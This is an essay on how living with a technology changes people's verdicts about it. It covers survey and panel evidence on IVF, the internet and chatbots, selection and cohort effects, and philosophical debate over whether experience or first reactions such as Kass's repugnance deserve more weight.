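# How exposure to new technologies changes people's verdicts about them

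## Verdicts, exposure and how change is measured

People often judge a new technology differently once it has become part of ordinary life, and their opinion of it can rise or fall. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) found that Australians' approval of in-vitro fertilisation (IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body) for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Over the same period, IVF went from being a novelty to producing nearly two babies in every hundred. Opinion of the internet fell as it spread. Pew Research Center's *Declining Majority of Online Adults Say the Internet Has Been Good* (2018) found that 70% of American internet users thought it was mostly good for society, down from 76% four years earlier.

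Such changes raise the questions of how exposure to a technology affects people's verdicts on it, and which verdict should count when those before and after exposure differ. A verdict is a person's overall judgement that a technology or a social arrangement is acceptable or not, good or bad. A first reaction is the verdict someone gives before any experience of the thing, usually based on a short description. An informed verdict comes from someone who has learned how the thing works and what resulted from it, either by living with it or by reading about it.

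Surveys and experiments can show much of what exposure does, but they cannot settle which verdict should count. Anyone who practises elicitation, meaning any procedure for finding out what people prefer, faces this problem, including pollsters and AI systems that ask people in conversation what sort of future they want.

### Kinds of exposure

Exposure means contact with the technology itself, through watching others use it, using it oneself, or growing up with it. Reading or hearing about it counts as information instead. Someone can know a great deal about IVF without ever having met a family that went through it.

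People often get information about a technology and exposure to it at the same time. Interviewers in the Australian polls gave no background on IVF beyond the question itself, so respondents had learned what they knew elsewhere. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that approval may have risen because of frequent media discussion of reproductive technology, which is a form of information, and the growing number of IVF babies, which is a form of exposure. Most of that exposure presumably came from watching others, since more people know an IVF child than have had the treatment. The polls can't separate the effects of information and exposure.

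People learn different things from using a technology than from watching it. Someone who writes letters with a chatbot learns whether the letters are any good, but almost nothing about how chatbots affect other people's jobs. People also don't always choose to use a technology. According to *From apps to AI search* (2025), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, about 30% of UK searches now bring up an AI-written overview. More than half of adults say they see these overviews often, in most cases without looking for them. People who seek out a technology may differ a good deal from those who come across it by chance.

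Researchers can't measure how growing up with a technology changes a person's mind about it, because someone who has never known the world without it has no first reaction to compare with. They can only compare that person with people born earlier. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of US adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, against 37% of those aged 50 and older. This gap can't be attributed to growing up with chatbots in the way the respondents' parents grew up with television, because even the youngest respondents were already fourteen or fifteen when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

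### Kinds of verdict

"Do you approve of it?" combines several questions: whether other people should be free to use a technology, whether the respondent would use it, and how it affects society. A person may think their neighbours should be free to confide in a chatbot, not want to do so themselves, and worry about what happens when millions of people do. A change in one of these verdicts is weak evidence of a change in another.

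People who use a technology can become more accepting of others using it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over time, participants agreed more strongly after the study than before it that it is acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. The average shift on the rating scale was small for advice (0.17), larger for care and friendship (about 0.45 and 0.47), and largest for sharing intimate information with an AI system (0.74). These ratings concern what other people may do, so they don't show whether participants would want a chatbot for a friend or would like to live in a society where many people had one. Approval also depends on who would use the technology. The Australians who backed IVF for married couples were much less supportive of donor sperm for single women.

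Use of a technology can grow even when most people do not think it is good for society. Ofcom found that British adults spent ten minutes a day longer online in 2025 than in the year before, while the share who thought the internet was good for society fell from 40% to 33%. In the United States, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, yet in the 2026 survey 40% expected AI's effect on society to be negative and only 16% expected it to be positive. Use is a poor measure of approval, since employers may leave workers little choice about using a technology. Gottfried and colleagues also found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work.

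People usually judge a technology's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. The Americans who were so gloomy about AI and society split 31% negative to 23% positive when asked about their own lives. Fox News' *Has the internet been good for society?* reported that 88% of internet users in 2018 called the internet good for them personally, down only two points since 2014, while the share calling it good for society fell six points. One reason for such gaps may be that people don't treat their own dealings with a technology as evidence about its wider effects. In an experiment by Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), described in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, talking to a chatbot changed how people felt about the chatbot but not their hopes for what AI might do for society.

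### Selection: an invented example

Suppose a shop in a town of 1,000 people is about to start selling a household robot. Before anyone owns one, 400 people approve of such robots and 600 disapprove. Over the next year, nobody changes their mind about the robots, but 240 of the approvers buy one, and so do 60 of the disapprovers, perhaps because their spouses want one.

A researcher now surveys the town. Of the 300 owners, 240 (80%) approve of robots, compared with 160 (23%) of the 700 people without one. Living with a robot hasn't changed anyone's mind, though the gap suggests that it wins people over. A year later, 40 of the reluctant owners have sold their robots, so 240 of the remaining 260 owners (92%) approve. The approval rate among owners has risen without anyone changing their mind, though it looks as if owners grow fonder of robots the longer they have them.

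This distortion is selection: the people who seek a thing out (and, in the second year, keep it) are those who already favour it. It also occurs in real studies. Psychologists had previously let people choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI system and given everyone what they chose; participants rated the AI's empathy higher. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a person or a chatbot, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The AI did better only among participants who had wanted to talk to it.

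Talking to the AI still made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had asked for a human but didn't get one. Evidence of selection therefore doesn't rule out an effect of exposure.

### What each kind of study can show

A single survey can only compare people with one another at one moment. *Panel surveys* (Lipps, 2021), a methods guide, shows the problem with a worked example on unemployment. At the time of a survey, employed people rate their wellbeing at 8 out of 10 on average and unemployed people at 6, so unemployment seems to lower wellbeing by two points. But before the second group lost their jobs, they averaged 8 and the others 9, so one point of the gap already existed. Over the period, everyone's rating fell by one point for unrelated reasons, and the newly unemployed fell by one point more. Job loss therefore accounts for one point, half of what the survey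 suggested. The same arithmetic applies when a survey compares people who own a robot with people who don't.

In repeated surveys, researchers ask new samples of people the same question year after year. The IVF and internet figures both come from surveys of this kind. In the robot town, repeated surveys of all the inhabitants would have correctly shown 40% approval every time, while surveys of owners alone would have shown the spurious rise from 80% to 92%. Pew Research Center asked its question about the internet only to internet users, at a time when older Americans were quickly adopting digital technology, so part of the change in its results may come from a change in who was online.

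Even when the samples cover everyone, the population itself changes. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, points out that public opinion can therefore change without anybody changing their mind. In this process, called cohort replacement, older people die and younger ones with different views take their place. The effect can be large. If 60% of the oldest quarter of a population approve of something, and over twenty years a younger quarter replaces them of whom 90% approve, overall approval rises by 7.5 points even if nobody changes their mind. For comparison, Australian approval of IVF rose by nine points. Firebaugh used repeated surveys to estimate how much cohort replacement and individual change each contributed to shifts in American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Both mattered, but the effect of cohort replacement was steadily in one direction,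 while the effect of individual change was erratic from survey to survey.

*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, a review of these methods, distinguishes changes due to getting older (age effects), the events of particular years (period effects) and the replacement of one generation by another (cohort effects). Data alone cannot separate these effects without further assumptions, because a person's year of birth is the survey year minus their age, so any two of these determine the third. The spread of a technology would normally count as a period effect, but if it mainly affects young people, it will look like a cohort effect.

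To see who changed their mind, researchers need a panel, a survey that goes back to the same people. Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, give the example of the dramatic shift in Americans' views on same-sex marriage. Polls recorded the shift, but repeated surveys of different people make it hard to tell how much of it came from individuals changing their verdicts, which is called within-person change. Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen (2023) call change at the level of individuals gross change and change in the total net change. Much of the gross change may not show up in the net change. Hillygus and Snell note that about 5% of American voters are undecided at any point in a campaign, and that panels show they aren't always the same people.

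Panels also have problems. Some participants drop out, and those who remain may differ from those who leave. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) went back after a year to the participants in a five-week experiment on emotional uses of AI and got answers from 114 of the original 149. If the missing 35 had tired of AI more than the rest, the remaining participants would look keener on it than the whole group was. Repeated interviewing can also change people's answers. The question has to stay the same too, which is difficult over many years. Even the short chatbot series from 2024 to 2026 contains a change of wording.

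A less obvious trouble is that much of the change in a panel doesn't last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, set out two models of how a person comes to answer the same question year after year. In the first, which they call active updating,

$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

person *i*'s answer at time *t* is the previous answer plus whatever new considerations, *v*, have come up since. Each change becomes the new starting point. In the other model, settled dispositions,

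$$y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}$$

the person has a fixed tendency, *U*, and new considerations push the answer about for a while before it drifts back. Two interviews cannot distinguish these, because either model allows the answer to move. A third can. If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third and the first adds nothing; if they have settled dispositions, the first answer is as good a guide as the second. Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, using panels from 2006 to 2014. Most of the apparent change was temporary or was measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat likelier among younger people, and for public behaviour and high-profile issues.

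That is a reason to be wary of any study that interviews people shortly before and shortly after they first encounter a technology. It does not prove that exposure cannot change minds permanently, because few of the 183 questions were about something people had only recently begun to live with.

A panel study doesn't fully rule out selection effects either. Comparing each person with their own past removes fixed differences between people, but not differences in how their views were already changing. In a Danish panel study by Isaksen, Schaarup, Bjerg and colleagues (2025), which *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* summarises, people who had tried ChatGPT were more likely than others to move from being unsure about AI in healthcare to seeing benefits in it. Using ChatGPT may have persuaded them, or the people who tried it may have been warming to AI anyway.

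A randomised experiment deals with this by taking the choice away. If a lottery gives robots to 500 of the 1,000 townspeople, the two halves will start with roughly the same share of approvers, and if a gap opens up later, the robots caused it. Interviewing people before and after also shows whose verdicts changed and what they were before. But experiments are usually short and small. Shi and colleagues could randomly assign a five-minute conversation, but researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up with a technology. Giving a device to a few hundred people also can't reproduce a society in which everyone has one, which is what people are judging when they say whether a technology has been good for society.

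### Three views of what a change shows

Suppose an ideal study, long and randomised with no drop-outs, found that half the opponents of a technology approved of it after living with it for five years. The study would show what exposure does, at least for that technology, but it would leave open which verdict should count. There are three main views on that question.

One view is that experience corrects first reactions, since people who have lived with a technology know more about it than people who have only heard it described. Another is that people merely adapt to what they have, so their later verdict is an adaptive preference, one that has shifted to fit what is available without any new reasons. A third is that exposure can change the standards by which people judge, and neither verdict is the right standard for judging the other.

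## The case for trusting people who have lived with a technology

When people disagree about whether a technology makes life better, those who have lived both with and without it seem the natural ones to ask. John Stuart Mill turned this idea into a test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that, quantity aside, one pleasure is more valuable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both prefer it, and not just because they think they ought to. He used the same test to compare whole ways of life.

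Mill's judges have to know both alternatives and be equally able to enjoy both. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought their verdict was final because there is nobody else to ask, since only people who have felt two pains can say which is worse. People who have tried only one way of life may be content with it, but "they only know their own side of the question".

The test doesn't always favour users when it is applied to technology. Someone who refuses to go online knows only one side, but so does someone who has never lived without the internet. The best judges are people who have spent years of adult life with the internet and years without it, and there are fewer of them every year.

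The requirement that judges can still enjoy both alternatives also rules out some experienced people. Mill called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that dies if people don't exercise it. He thought people who settle for lesser pleasures have often lost the ability to enjoy better ones. Someone who used to read novels but has no patience for them after ten years of watching short videos has experienced both but is no longer a fair judge. But this requirement is easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes the majority's verdict can claim that the majority has lost the capacity to judge.

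### What a fully informed person would want

Few people know everything relevant to a choice, so later philosophers asked what people would want if they did. Robert Noggle gives a simple case in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*. Dave is an unhappy loner whose life would be much richer with a cat, but he has never thought of getting one. He doesn't want a cat, but he would if he knew what he was missing. According to full-information accounts, a person's good depends on what they would want if fully informed. Richard Brandt gave an influential version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), in which the desires that count are those that would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the relevant facts.

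Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, refines this idea by imagining a person, A, who is given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton calls the result A+. To work out what is good for A, he asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because their situations differ. A+ has no use for more information, for instance, while A may need it badly.

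His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids, how quickly they would help and what would happen if Lonnie went without them. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids.

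Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus favors them. Lonnie-Plus gets the answer right because he knows those facts. People who have lived with a technology are roughly in Lonnie-Plus's position, and on this account their verdict deserves weight to the extent that it comes from what they have learned. But living with a technology can change people's psychology as well as inform them, and Railton warns in a footnote that giving someone the information may also change the psychology one is trying to measure.

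The refinement also affects what a pollster should ask. A man who plays an online game for six hours a day may be unwilling to give it up and still wish he had never started. "Would you advise your earlier self to take it up?" is closer to Railton's question than "Are you glad to have it?", which measures what he wants now.

### How well people predict their own feelings

It is useful to consult people who have tried a technology partly because others may not accurately foresee how it would affect them. Psychologists who study affective forecasting, people's predictions of their own feelings, have found that these predictions are often wrong. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe an "impact bias", a tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect one's feelings. A buyer may expect a new car to give more pleasure, and for longer, than it will. One cause is focalism,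 in which people imagine the event and forget everything else that will be on their minds. Football fans who predict how they will feel after a big win don't think about the deadlines waiting for them at work.

In 1994, psychologists approached 57 voters leaving a polling station at the University of Texas at Austin and asked how happy they would be a month after the election for governor if each candidate won. George Bush beat Ann Richards, and the researchers reached 25 of the voters by telephone a month later. On a scale from 1 to 7, Richards's supporters had put their happiness at 5.0 before the result and expected it to be 4.1 if Bush won, but it was 5.3. Bush's supporters were about as happy as they had expected to be.

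The same team also studied how long people expected disappointment to last. Assistant professors predicted that their happiness would average 3.4 over the five years after failing to get tenure (a permanent post), and 5.9 if they succeeded. Former colleagues who had missed out in the previous five years averaged 4.7, and those who had succeeded averaged 5.2. Predictions for the following five years were about right. Only seven people had recently missed out, and they may have been the ones who cared least about tenure, which is the selection problem again. The election study avoids that problem because it followed the same people over time.

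Across these two studies and a third on romantic break-ups, people overestimated the effect of bad events much more than the effect of good ones. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum), the effect size was about 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones. If the same is true of technologies, there is more reason to discount people's fears than their hopes.

The size of the bias is in dispute. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that part of it came from the way researchers asked their questions. Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, they had 394 students predict their happiness if Barack Obama won and if John McCain won. Half predicted their happiness "in general" and half their happiness about the result. Within three days of the election, the students reported either their general happiness or their happiness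 about the result. Those who predicted and reported their feelings about the result were accurate. Students overestimated the election's effect on their happiness only when they predicted their general happiness and later reported it without any mention of the election. Follow-up studies found that most people misread the "in general" question as being about the event, and that clarifying it reduced the error. Levine and colleagues didn't test how well people predict how long their feelings will last.

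Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that their critics had left out many contrary studies and miscoded some of those they included. Both sides accept that people tend to overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness. But a verdict on a technology is more like a feeling about an event than like general happiness. A woman who says she would hate to see a robot looking after her father may be right about how she would feel whenever she thought of it, and wrong only about how often that would be. Research on affective forecasting gives her reason to doubt that the robot would make her miserable, but much less reason to doubt that she would keep disapproving of it.

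The Texas election study did find a change in people's verdicts, but it can't have come from experience of Bush as governor. Before the election, Richards's supporters rated his likely quality as a governor at 2.9 out of 7 and expected to rate him the same a month later if he won. A month after he won, they rated him at 3.6, although he hadn't yet taken office. The researchers suggest that people unconsciously make the best of what they are stuck with. A rise in approval of a technology could likewise be an adaptive preference rather than a correction based on experience.

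People don't overestimate every harm. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* singles out chronic pain and mental illness as problems that outsiders probably underrate, because they are hard to imagine and sufferers don't get used to them. People might therefore worry too little about a technology that caused this kind of harm until they had lived with it. This is still a reason to consult those who have, because their reports would correct both overestimates and underestimates.

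### The visitor from the eighteenth century

In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. He thinks Franklin, who was intelligent and forward-looking, would probably agree that life had improved but would also be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened" by much of what he saw. Yudkowsky expects that a good future would shock people today in the same way, partly because it would be better. As examples of how moral standards change, he points out that people in the sixteenth century set cats on fire for entertainment, and that a man could slap a woman in a 1950s film.

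If Franklin would be alarmed by a world that is better than his own, then alarm is weak evidence that a future is bad. Suppose, for illustration, that one future in ten is good, and that a visitor from today would be alarmed by 90% of the good futures two centuries away and 99% of the bad ones. Learning that the visitor is alarmed by a given future would then lower the chance that it is good from 10% to about 9%.

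That future was probably bad before the visitor arrived, and it probably still is. The argument doesn't imply that a shocking future is a good one, and Yudkowsky himself rejects that inference. He writes that most possible changes are for the worse and that very few discomforts come from improvement. The argument also applies only to the visitor's alarm, not to the reasons for it. If the visitor objects that the police can read everyone's letters, people can check whether that is true and how much it matters.

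A weakness of the Franklin example as an argument for trusting experience is that the people who say life has improved since his day grew up with the results. Anyone who doubts that their verdict should count will doubt the example too. Franklin's own verdict, after he had got over the shock and learned about vaccines and the abolition of slavery, would be better evidence, but Yudkowsky can only guess what it would be.

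Yudkowsky also describes trying to invent a better world that would offend him. In this world, people keep scientific knowledge secret so that others can have the pleasure of discovering it, and there are no textbooks. After imagining it for a while, he began to think that getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea. He had no new evidence that it would work, but familiarity, even with an imaginary world, had been enough to soften his first reaction.

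Ronald Bailey makes the argument from history in Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*. In 1966 the president of the World Methodist Council warned that easy access to contraceptives would produce "an evil brood of moral deterioration". Decades later, a Harris poll found that 86% of Americans thought the availability of the birth control pill was good for society. Bailey expects the public to accept human cloning and genetic enhancement in the same way. But all his examples are technologies that people came to accept, and approval of the internet has fallen. Much of the shift in favour of the pill must also have come from younger generations replacing older ones, rather than from people changing their minds.

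### Whether one mind could compare the alternatives

Full-information accounts depend on an adviser who understands every alternative from the inside. In a 1995 article reviewed by Norlin (1995), Connie Rosati doubted that such a person was possible. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy to imagine, because eating one doesn't change a person's tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of obtuseness is different, because only a certain sort of person can appreciate either. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Rosati also asked why anyone should care what the adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of themselves is obsessed with it.

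Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable" for related reasons. Suppose the adviser learns about each life by living it. If they remember the earlier lives, they can't experience a later one as someone who had known nothing else would. A person who remembers electric light can't find out what night was like for a villager who had never seen such light. If they forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, they will look back from a standpoint that none of those lives contained, and may judge them quite differently than they did at the time.

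One reply is that this demands too much of the adviser. The writer Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism* and finds that it assumes the adviser must never make a mistake. Without that assumption, the adviser can have incomplete information and still be worth listening to. Norlin similarly argues that Rosati's objections apply to a person who knows everything about her options, but not to one who knows all she is capable of knowing. Beaulieu argues in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) that people should care what the adviser thinks because their motivations already include ideals about what kind of person to be. Someone who wishes they were more sympathetic would then have a reason to listen to a more sympathetic adviser.

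These replies are good enough for many technologies. A commuter who remembers driving into a city before and after it introduced a charge can compare the two well enough without being omniscient. The replies work less well for a technology that changes what its users care about, a problem philosophers now discuss as "transformative experience". For such a technology, researchers could at least compare people who took it up with people who gave it up. If both groups prefer life with it, that preference doesn't depend on whether they lived with or without it first. If each group prefers whatever it has now, neither verdict helps someone much in deciding whether to start.

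Having lived a life doesn't guarantee a sound verdict on it either. Yudkowsky gives the example of heroin in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. The essay is about coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. Mill could answer that the addict can no longer enjoy the alternative. Railton could answer that a fully informed adviser would know where the craving came from and wouldn't recommend acquiring it. Both answers require finding out why experienced people hold their verdict, as well as how many hold it.

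### Costs to other people

Many of a technology's harms may fall on people who don't use it. Suppose that in the town with household robots, each of the 300 owners gains ten units of wellbeing, while each of the 700 other residents loses five because the robots film them in the street. Every owner might sincerely approve of the robots, even though the town as a whole would be 500 units worse off.

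On both Mill's and Railton's accounts, internet users have more authority when they say that the internet is good for them personally than when they say that it is good for society. Mill's judges decide which way of life is more agreeable "apart from its moral attributes and from its consequences", and his standard for actions is the happiness of everyone they affect. Railton's A+ settles only what is good for A. Railton accepts that some people might have a real interest in things that others find wrong or repulsive, and says that the objection to those things is then a moral one.

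The same reasoning applies to people harmed by a technology, whether or not they use it. Someone who lives beside a main road has lived with cars and knows about the noise, just as a driver knows what it is like to own one. But some harms are spread so thinly, or arrive so late, that nobody can notice them in their own life. If exhaust fumes slightly raise the rate of heart attacks across a city, no resident can tell from experience whether their own was one of the extra ones. An epidemiologist who has never owned a car is better placed to estimate how many there were.

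## The case for giving weight to first reactions

Someone who trusts a first reaction over the verdict of experienced users may be claiming that early revulsion can contain a moral insight that people can't yet put into words and may later lose. Or they may be claiming only that later acceptance may show nothing, because people get used to bad things as well as good ones. The second claim can be true even if the first is false. For example, a person could think the early objections to railways were baseless and still deny that passengers' later contentment proved it.

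### Repugnance as evidence

In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult. Leon Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, argued that the United States should ban human cloning. Kass, a physician and biochemist who had turned to ethics, noticed that people most often described human cloning with words like "grotesque" and "revolting". Believers, atheists and scientists all used them. Most of them couldn't say exactly what was wrong with cloning, but Kass thought they might still be right.

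He accepts that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, "though, one must add, not always for the better". But in crucial cases he thinks repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully articulate. His examples include incest between a father and a consenting daughter, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse and eating human flesh. Hardly anyone can give an argument against these that is as strong as the horror they feel, and hardly anyone decides that the horror must therefore be a mistake. Kass is more suspicious of people who try to explain it away, for instance by saying that the trouble with incest is the genetic risk of inbreeding. (If that were the whole trouble, contraception would solve it.)

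He argues that widespread horror is prima facie evidence that something is wrong, so anyone who wants to dismiss it as timidity or superstition bears the burden of proof. He also tries to put part of the horror into words. A cloned child, he says, would grow up being compared with someone who had already lived with the same genes. Choosing those genes in advance would make having a child more like manufacturing one, and would give parents a kind of despotic power. Readers can assess these objections without feeling any revulsion, so the appeal to repugnance matters mainly if they find the objections too weak to justify a ban.

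The weak point in Kass's argument is the phrase "crucial cases". He says that cloning repels people because they sense a violation, not because it is strange or new. It is hard to see how anyone could tell by introspection which of these is the cause. The Methodist leader who expected contraceptives to cause moral deterioration presumably also thought he was sensing a violation.

A friend asked Kass to suppose that human beings had always reproduced asexually and that inventors were now proposing sex, with the promise of hardier and more varied children. Would he have to defend asexual reproduction because it was natural? Kass answered that human life could never have existed without sexual reproduction, because sexual desire is the root of sociability and of people's higher aspirations. That may be a good reason to value sex, but it doesn't answer the friend's question, which resembles what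 philosophers call the reversal test. If people in that imaginary world would be repelled by sex, some of the repugnance at cloning probably comes from its novelty.

### What Kass conceded about IVF

Kass had also opposed IVF years before the first birth, so his record shows what happened to one set of first reactions. In 1971 he told doctors that they had no ethical way even to try IVF, because the risk of deformity was unknown, animal experiments couldn't rule it out, and a child who didn't yet exist couldn't consent to it. He called for a moratorium until researchers could assure that IVF was safe. In *Making Babies* (1972), an essay for the journal The Public Interest, he warned that the campaign to conquer nature would soon turn on human beings. He concluded, as Kass (1979) later summed it up, that it would be foolish to acquire and use these powers.

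Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in Britain in 1978, apparently healthy. The American government was then considering whether to pay for research on the technique and asked Kass for advice. In his paper, published in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), he conceded a good deal. He no longer wanted doctors to exclude all risk to the child, only risk greater than that of ordinary conception, since society lets known carriers of genetic disease have children and shouldn't hold infertile couples to a stricter standard. He thought using IVF to treat infertility was compatible with respect for human life. He even accepted the loss of spare embryos, because more than half of naturally fertilised eggs are also lost. He had no objection on grounds of family and lineage if couples used IVF only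 to have a child of their own, and he did not want the law to forbid IVF.

But Kass still doubted that it was wise to go ahead, in the clinic or in the laboratory. He thought nobody had yet shown that the risks were low enough. He opposed most experiments on embryos and wanted the government not to encourage embryo donation or surrogate pregnancy. His first recommendation was that it fund none of the work. Crisis Magazine's *The Puzzle of Leon Kass* (2002) therefore overstates his 1979 position when it reports that he said he saw no harm in IVF for infertile married couples. His view had softened further by the time he spoke to the magazine. He said that IVF had turned out to be mostly safe and that its use for infertile couples was justifiable on balance, though not "absolutely innocent". He had met some of the children and was delighted that they existed.

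Kass told the Ethics Advisory Board that his feelings were still negative, "though less intensely so", and that he couldn't decide whether the change came from greater understanding or from callousness. In a footnote, he reports that a colleague noticed the milder tone and took it as an ironic demonstration of how people get used to their technological nightmares.

His reasons suggest that both explanations were partly right. His new standard for risk rests on an argument about equal treatment that anyone can examine, and his later acceptance of IVF rests partly on the health of the children. Defenders of experience have corrections like these in mind. But he also said his view had become milder because changes in sexual behaviour and family life were already challenging the values that IVF might threaten, perhaps more severely. That may make IVF less worrying by comparison, but it is no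 reason to think IVF harmless to those values.

At least one of his early worries has also held up. He argued in 1979 that knowing clearly who one's parents are matters to one's sense of identity, and pointed to adopted children who were pressing for information about their biological parents. Britain ended anonymity for new sperm and egg donors in 2005, so that children conceived with their help could later identify them. People had kept IVF and also acted on the objection, which they could do because someone had stated it.

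### Disgust and injustice

Disgust has often led people to believe that their neighbours were foul. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004), in *Hiding from Humanity*, argues that lawmakers should be wary of it because it is linked to an unrealistic wish to be invulnerable. In a later book, excerpted in First Things' *Two kinds of disgust*, she separates disgust at primary objects, such as excrement and corpses, from projective disgust, in which people attribute the same foulness to a group of human beings. Upper-caste Indians who wouldn't take food from people they called untouchable felt projective disgust. She thinks many opponents of gay equality feel it too, and The Nation's *Back Talk* summarises their feelings as an anxiety about contamination and a fear of the body's animal nature. All these people were as sure as Kass that they had sensed a violation and were not merely reacting to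 something unfamiliar.

Nussbaum also reports that the legal scholar William Miller measures a society's civilisation by the barriers it has put between itself and the disgusting. A strict caste system would count as fairly civilised by that measure.

She also argues that the right response to Kass's example of mutilating a corpse is anger, because the act gravely harms the people who loved the dead person. Anger involves a claim about who suffered and how, which others can check, whereas disgust only makes people want to keep away. This argument covers most of Kass's list, but perhaps not a body that nobody mourns, or incest between consenting adults. Readers who still feel that something is wrong in those cases will think Kass has a point.

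Another philosopher, Daniel Kelly, reaches a similar conclusion from evolution in *Yuck!* (2011). Disgust developed to protect people from poison and disease, and it is overcautious because refusing a good meal does much less harm than eating a bad one. Human groups later came to use the same emotion to enforce their rules and mark off outsiders, and it kept its tendency to false alarms. Kelly concludes that people's disgust at something is no evidence that it is wrong. His account also suggests that Kass's argument might apply only to technologies that provoke disgust. Techniques that involve eggs, blood and organs are likely to do so whether or not they are harmful. The internet and the congestion charge never disgusted many people, so a defender of first reactions to them needs another argument.

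Others have defended Kass's position. The blog post *Ashamed of Shame, Disgusted with Disgust* (2004) argues that Nussbaum's objections to disgust and shame could also be raised against many other moral sentiments, such as anger, which has driven many lynch mobs. It argues that disgust is a good starting point for public reasoning, and that something has gone wrong only if the discussion stays there. An essay in Commonweal compares repugnance to the inner voice of Socrates, which warned him against actions but never told him what to do.

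On this view, revulsion is a reason to stop and look for harm, but it loses its force if a long search finds none. It would not have justified the injustices Nussbaum describes, since people have searched for harm in same-sex love for a very long time and found little except their own disgust. Kass wants a stronger claim, because he thinks revulsion can be right even when the search finds no harm. But someone who has read Nussbaum and Kelly can still accept the weaker one.

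### How approval rises without new reasons

The second claim depends on whether approval can rise for reasons unrelated to the technology's merits, not on anyone's insight. Psychologists and economists know of several such reasons.

Status quo bias is a preference for a state of affairs because it already exists. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in 1988, after giving people choices such as how to invest an inheritance. Some participants saw only a list of investments, while others also learned that much of the money was already in one of them. People chose an investment more often when it already held much of the money, although its prospects were the same.

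One likely cause is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Suppose losses count double, and a household robot saves its owner housework worth 6 units but takes away privacy worth 4 units. Before buying the robot, a person compares a gain of 6 with a loss that feels like 8, and decides against it. Once the robot is in the house, getting rid of it would mean losing the help, which feels like a loss of 12, and gaining only 4 in privacy. The same person now wants to keep it, even without having learned anything new about robots.

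Samuelson and Zeckhauser also recognised that staying put is often sensible because change is costly. A city with suburbs built around the car would suffer badly without cars. Its residents can be right to keep their cars, but that doesn't show that it was right to build the suburbs that way.

Repetition can also produce liking. The psychologist Robert Zajonc reported in 1968 that people gave better ratings to nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces the more often they had seen them, up to 25 times. Nobody had told them anything about these things, so they had no new reasons to like them. Kass suspected something similar when he complained that films, cartoons and jokes had got people used to the idea of human cloning long before it was possible. But Zajonc's materials were mostly neutral to begin with, and later experimenters found that repetition may fail to improve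 people's opinion of things they dislike at the start, or may make it worse. The effect better explains how people come to accept a delivery robot on the pavement than how they get over horror.

Adaptive preferences are the third mechanism. The philosopher Jon Elster took the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides, without tasting one, that they are sour. The fox relieves his frustration by ceasing to want the grapes. Elster stresses that this happens without the fox being aware of it, unlike a deliberate decision to accept one's situation.

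People are more often unable to avoid a new technology than unable to get it. An office worker whose employer installs monitoring software may resent it for a few months, tire of resenting it and conclude that it isn't so bad. The Texans whose opinion of George Bush had improved a month after he won, before he took office, seem to have done something similar.

Elster suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. A learned preference should persist when the available options change, while an adaptive one should change with them. If the employer removes the software and the staff ask for it back, they had probably found some use for it. If they soon say they never liked it, their earlier approval was probably adaptive. Employers and governments seldom run this test, because they rarely take a technology away once it has spread.

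### Steam trains and transporters

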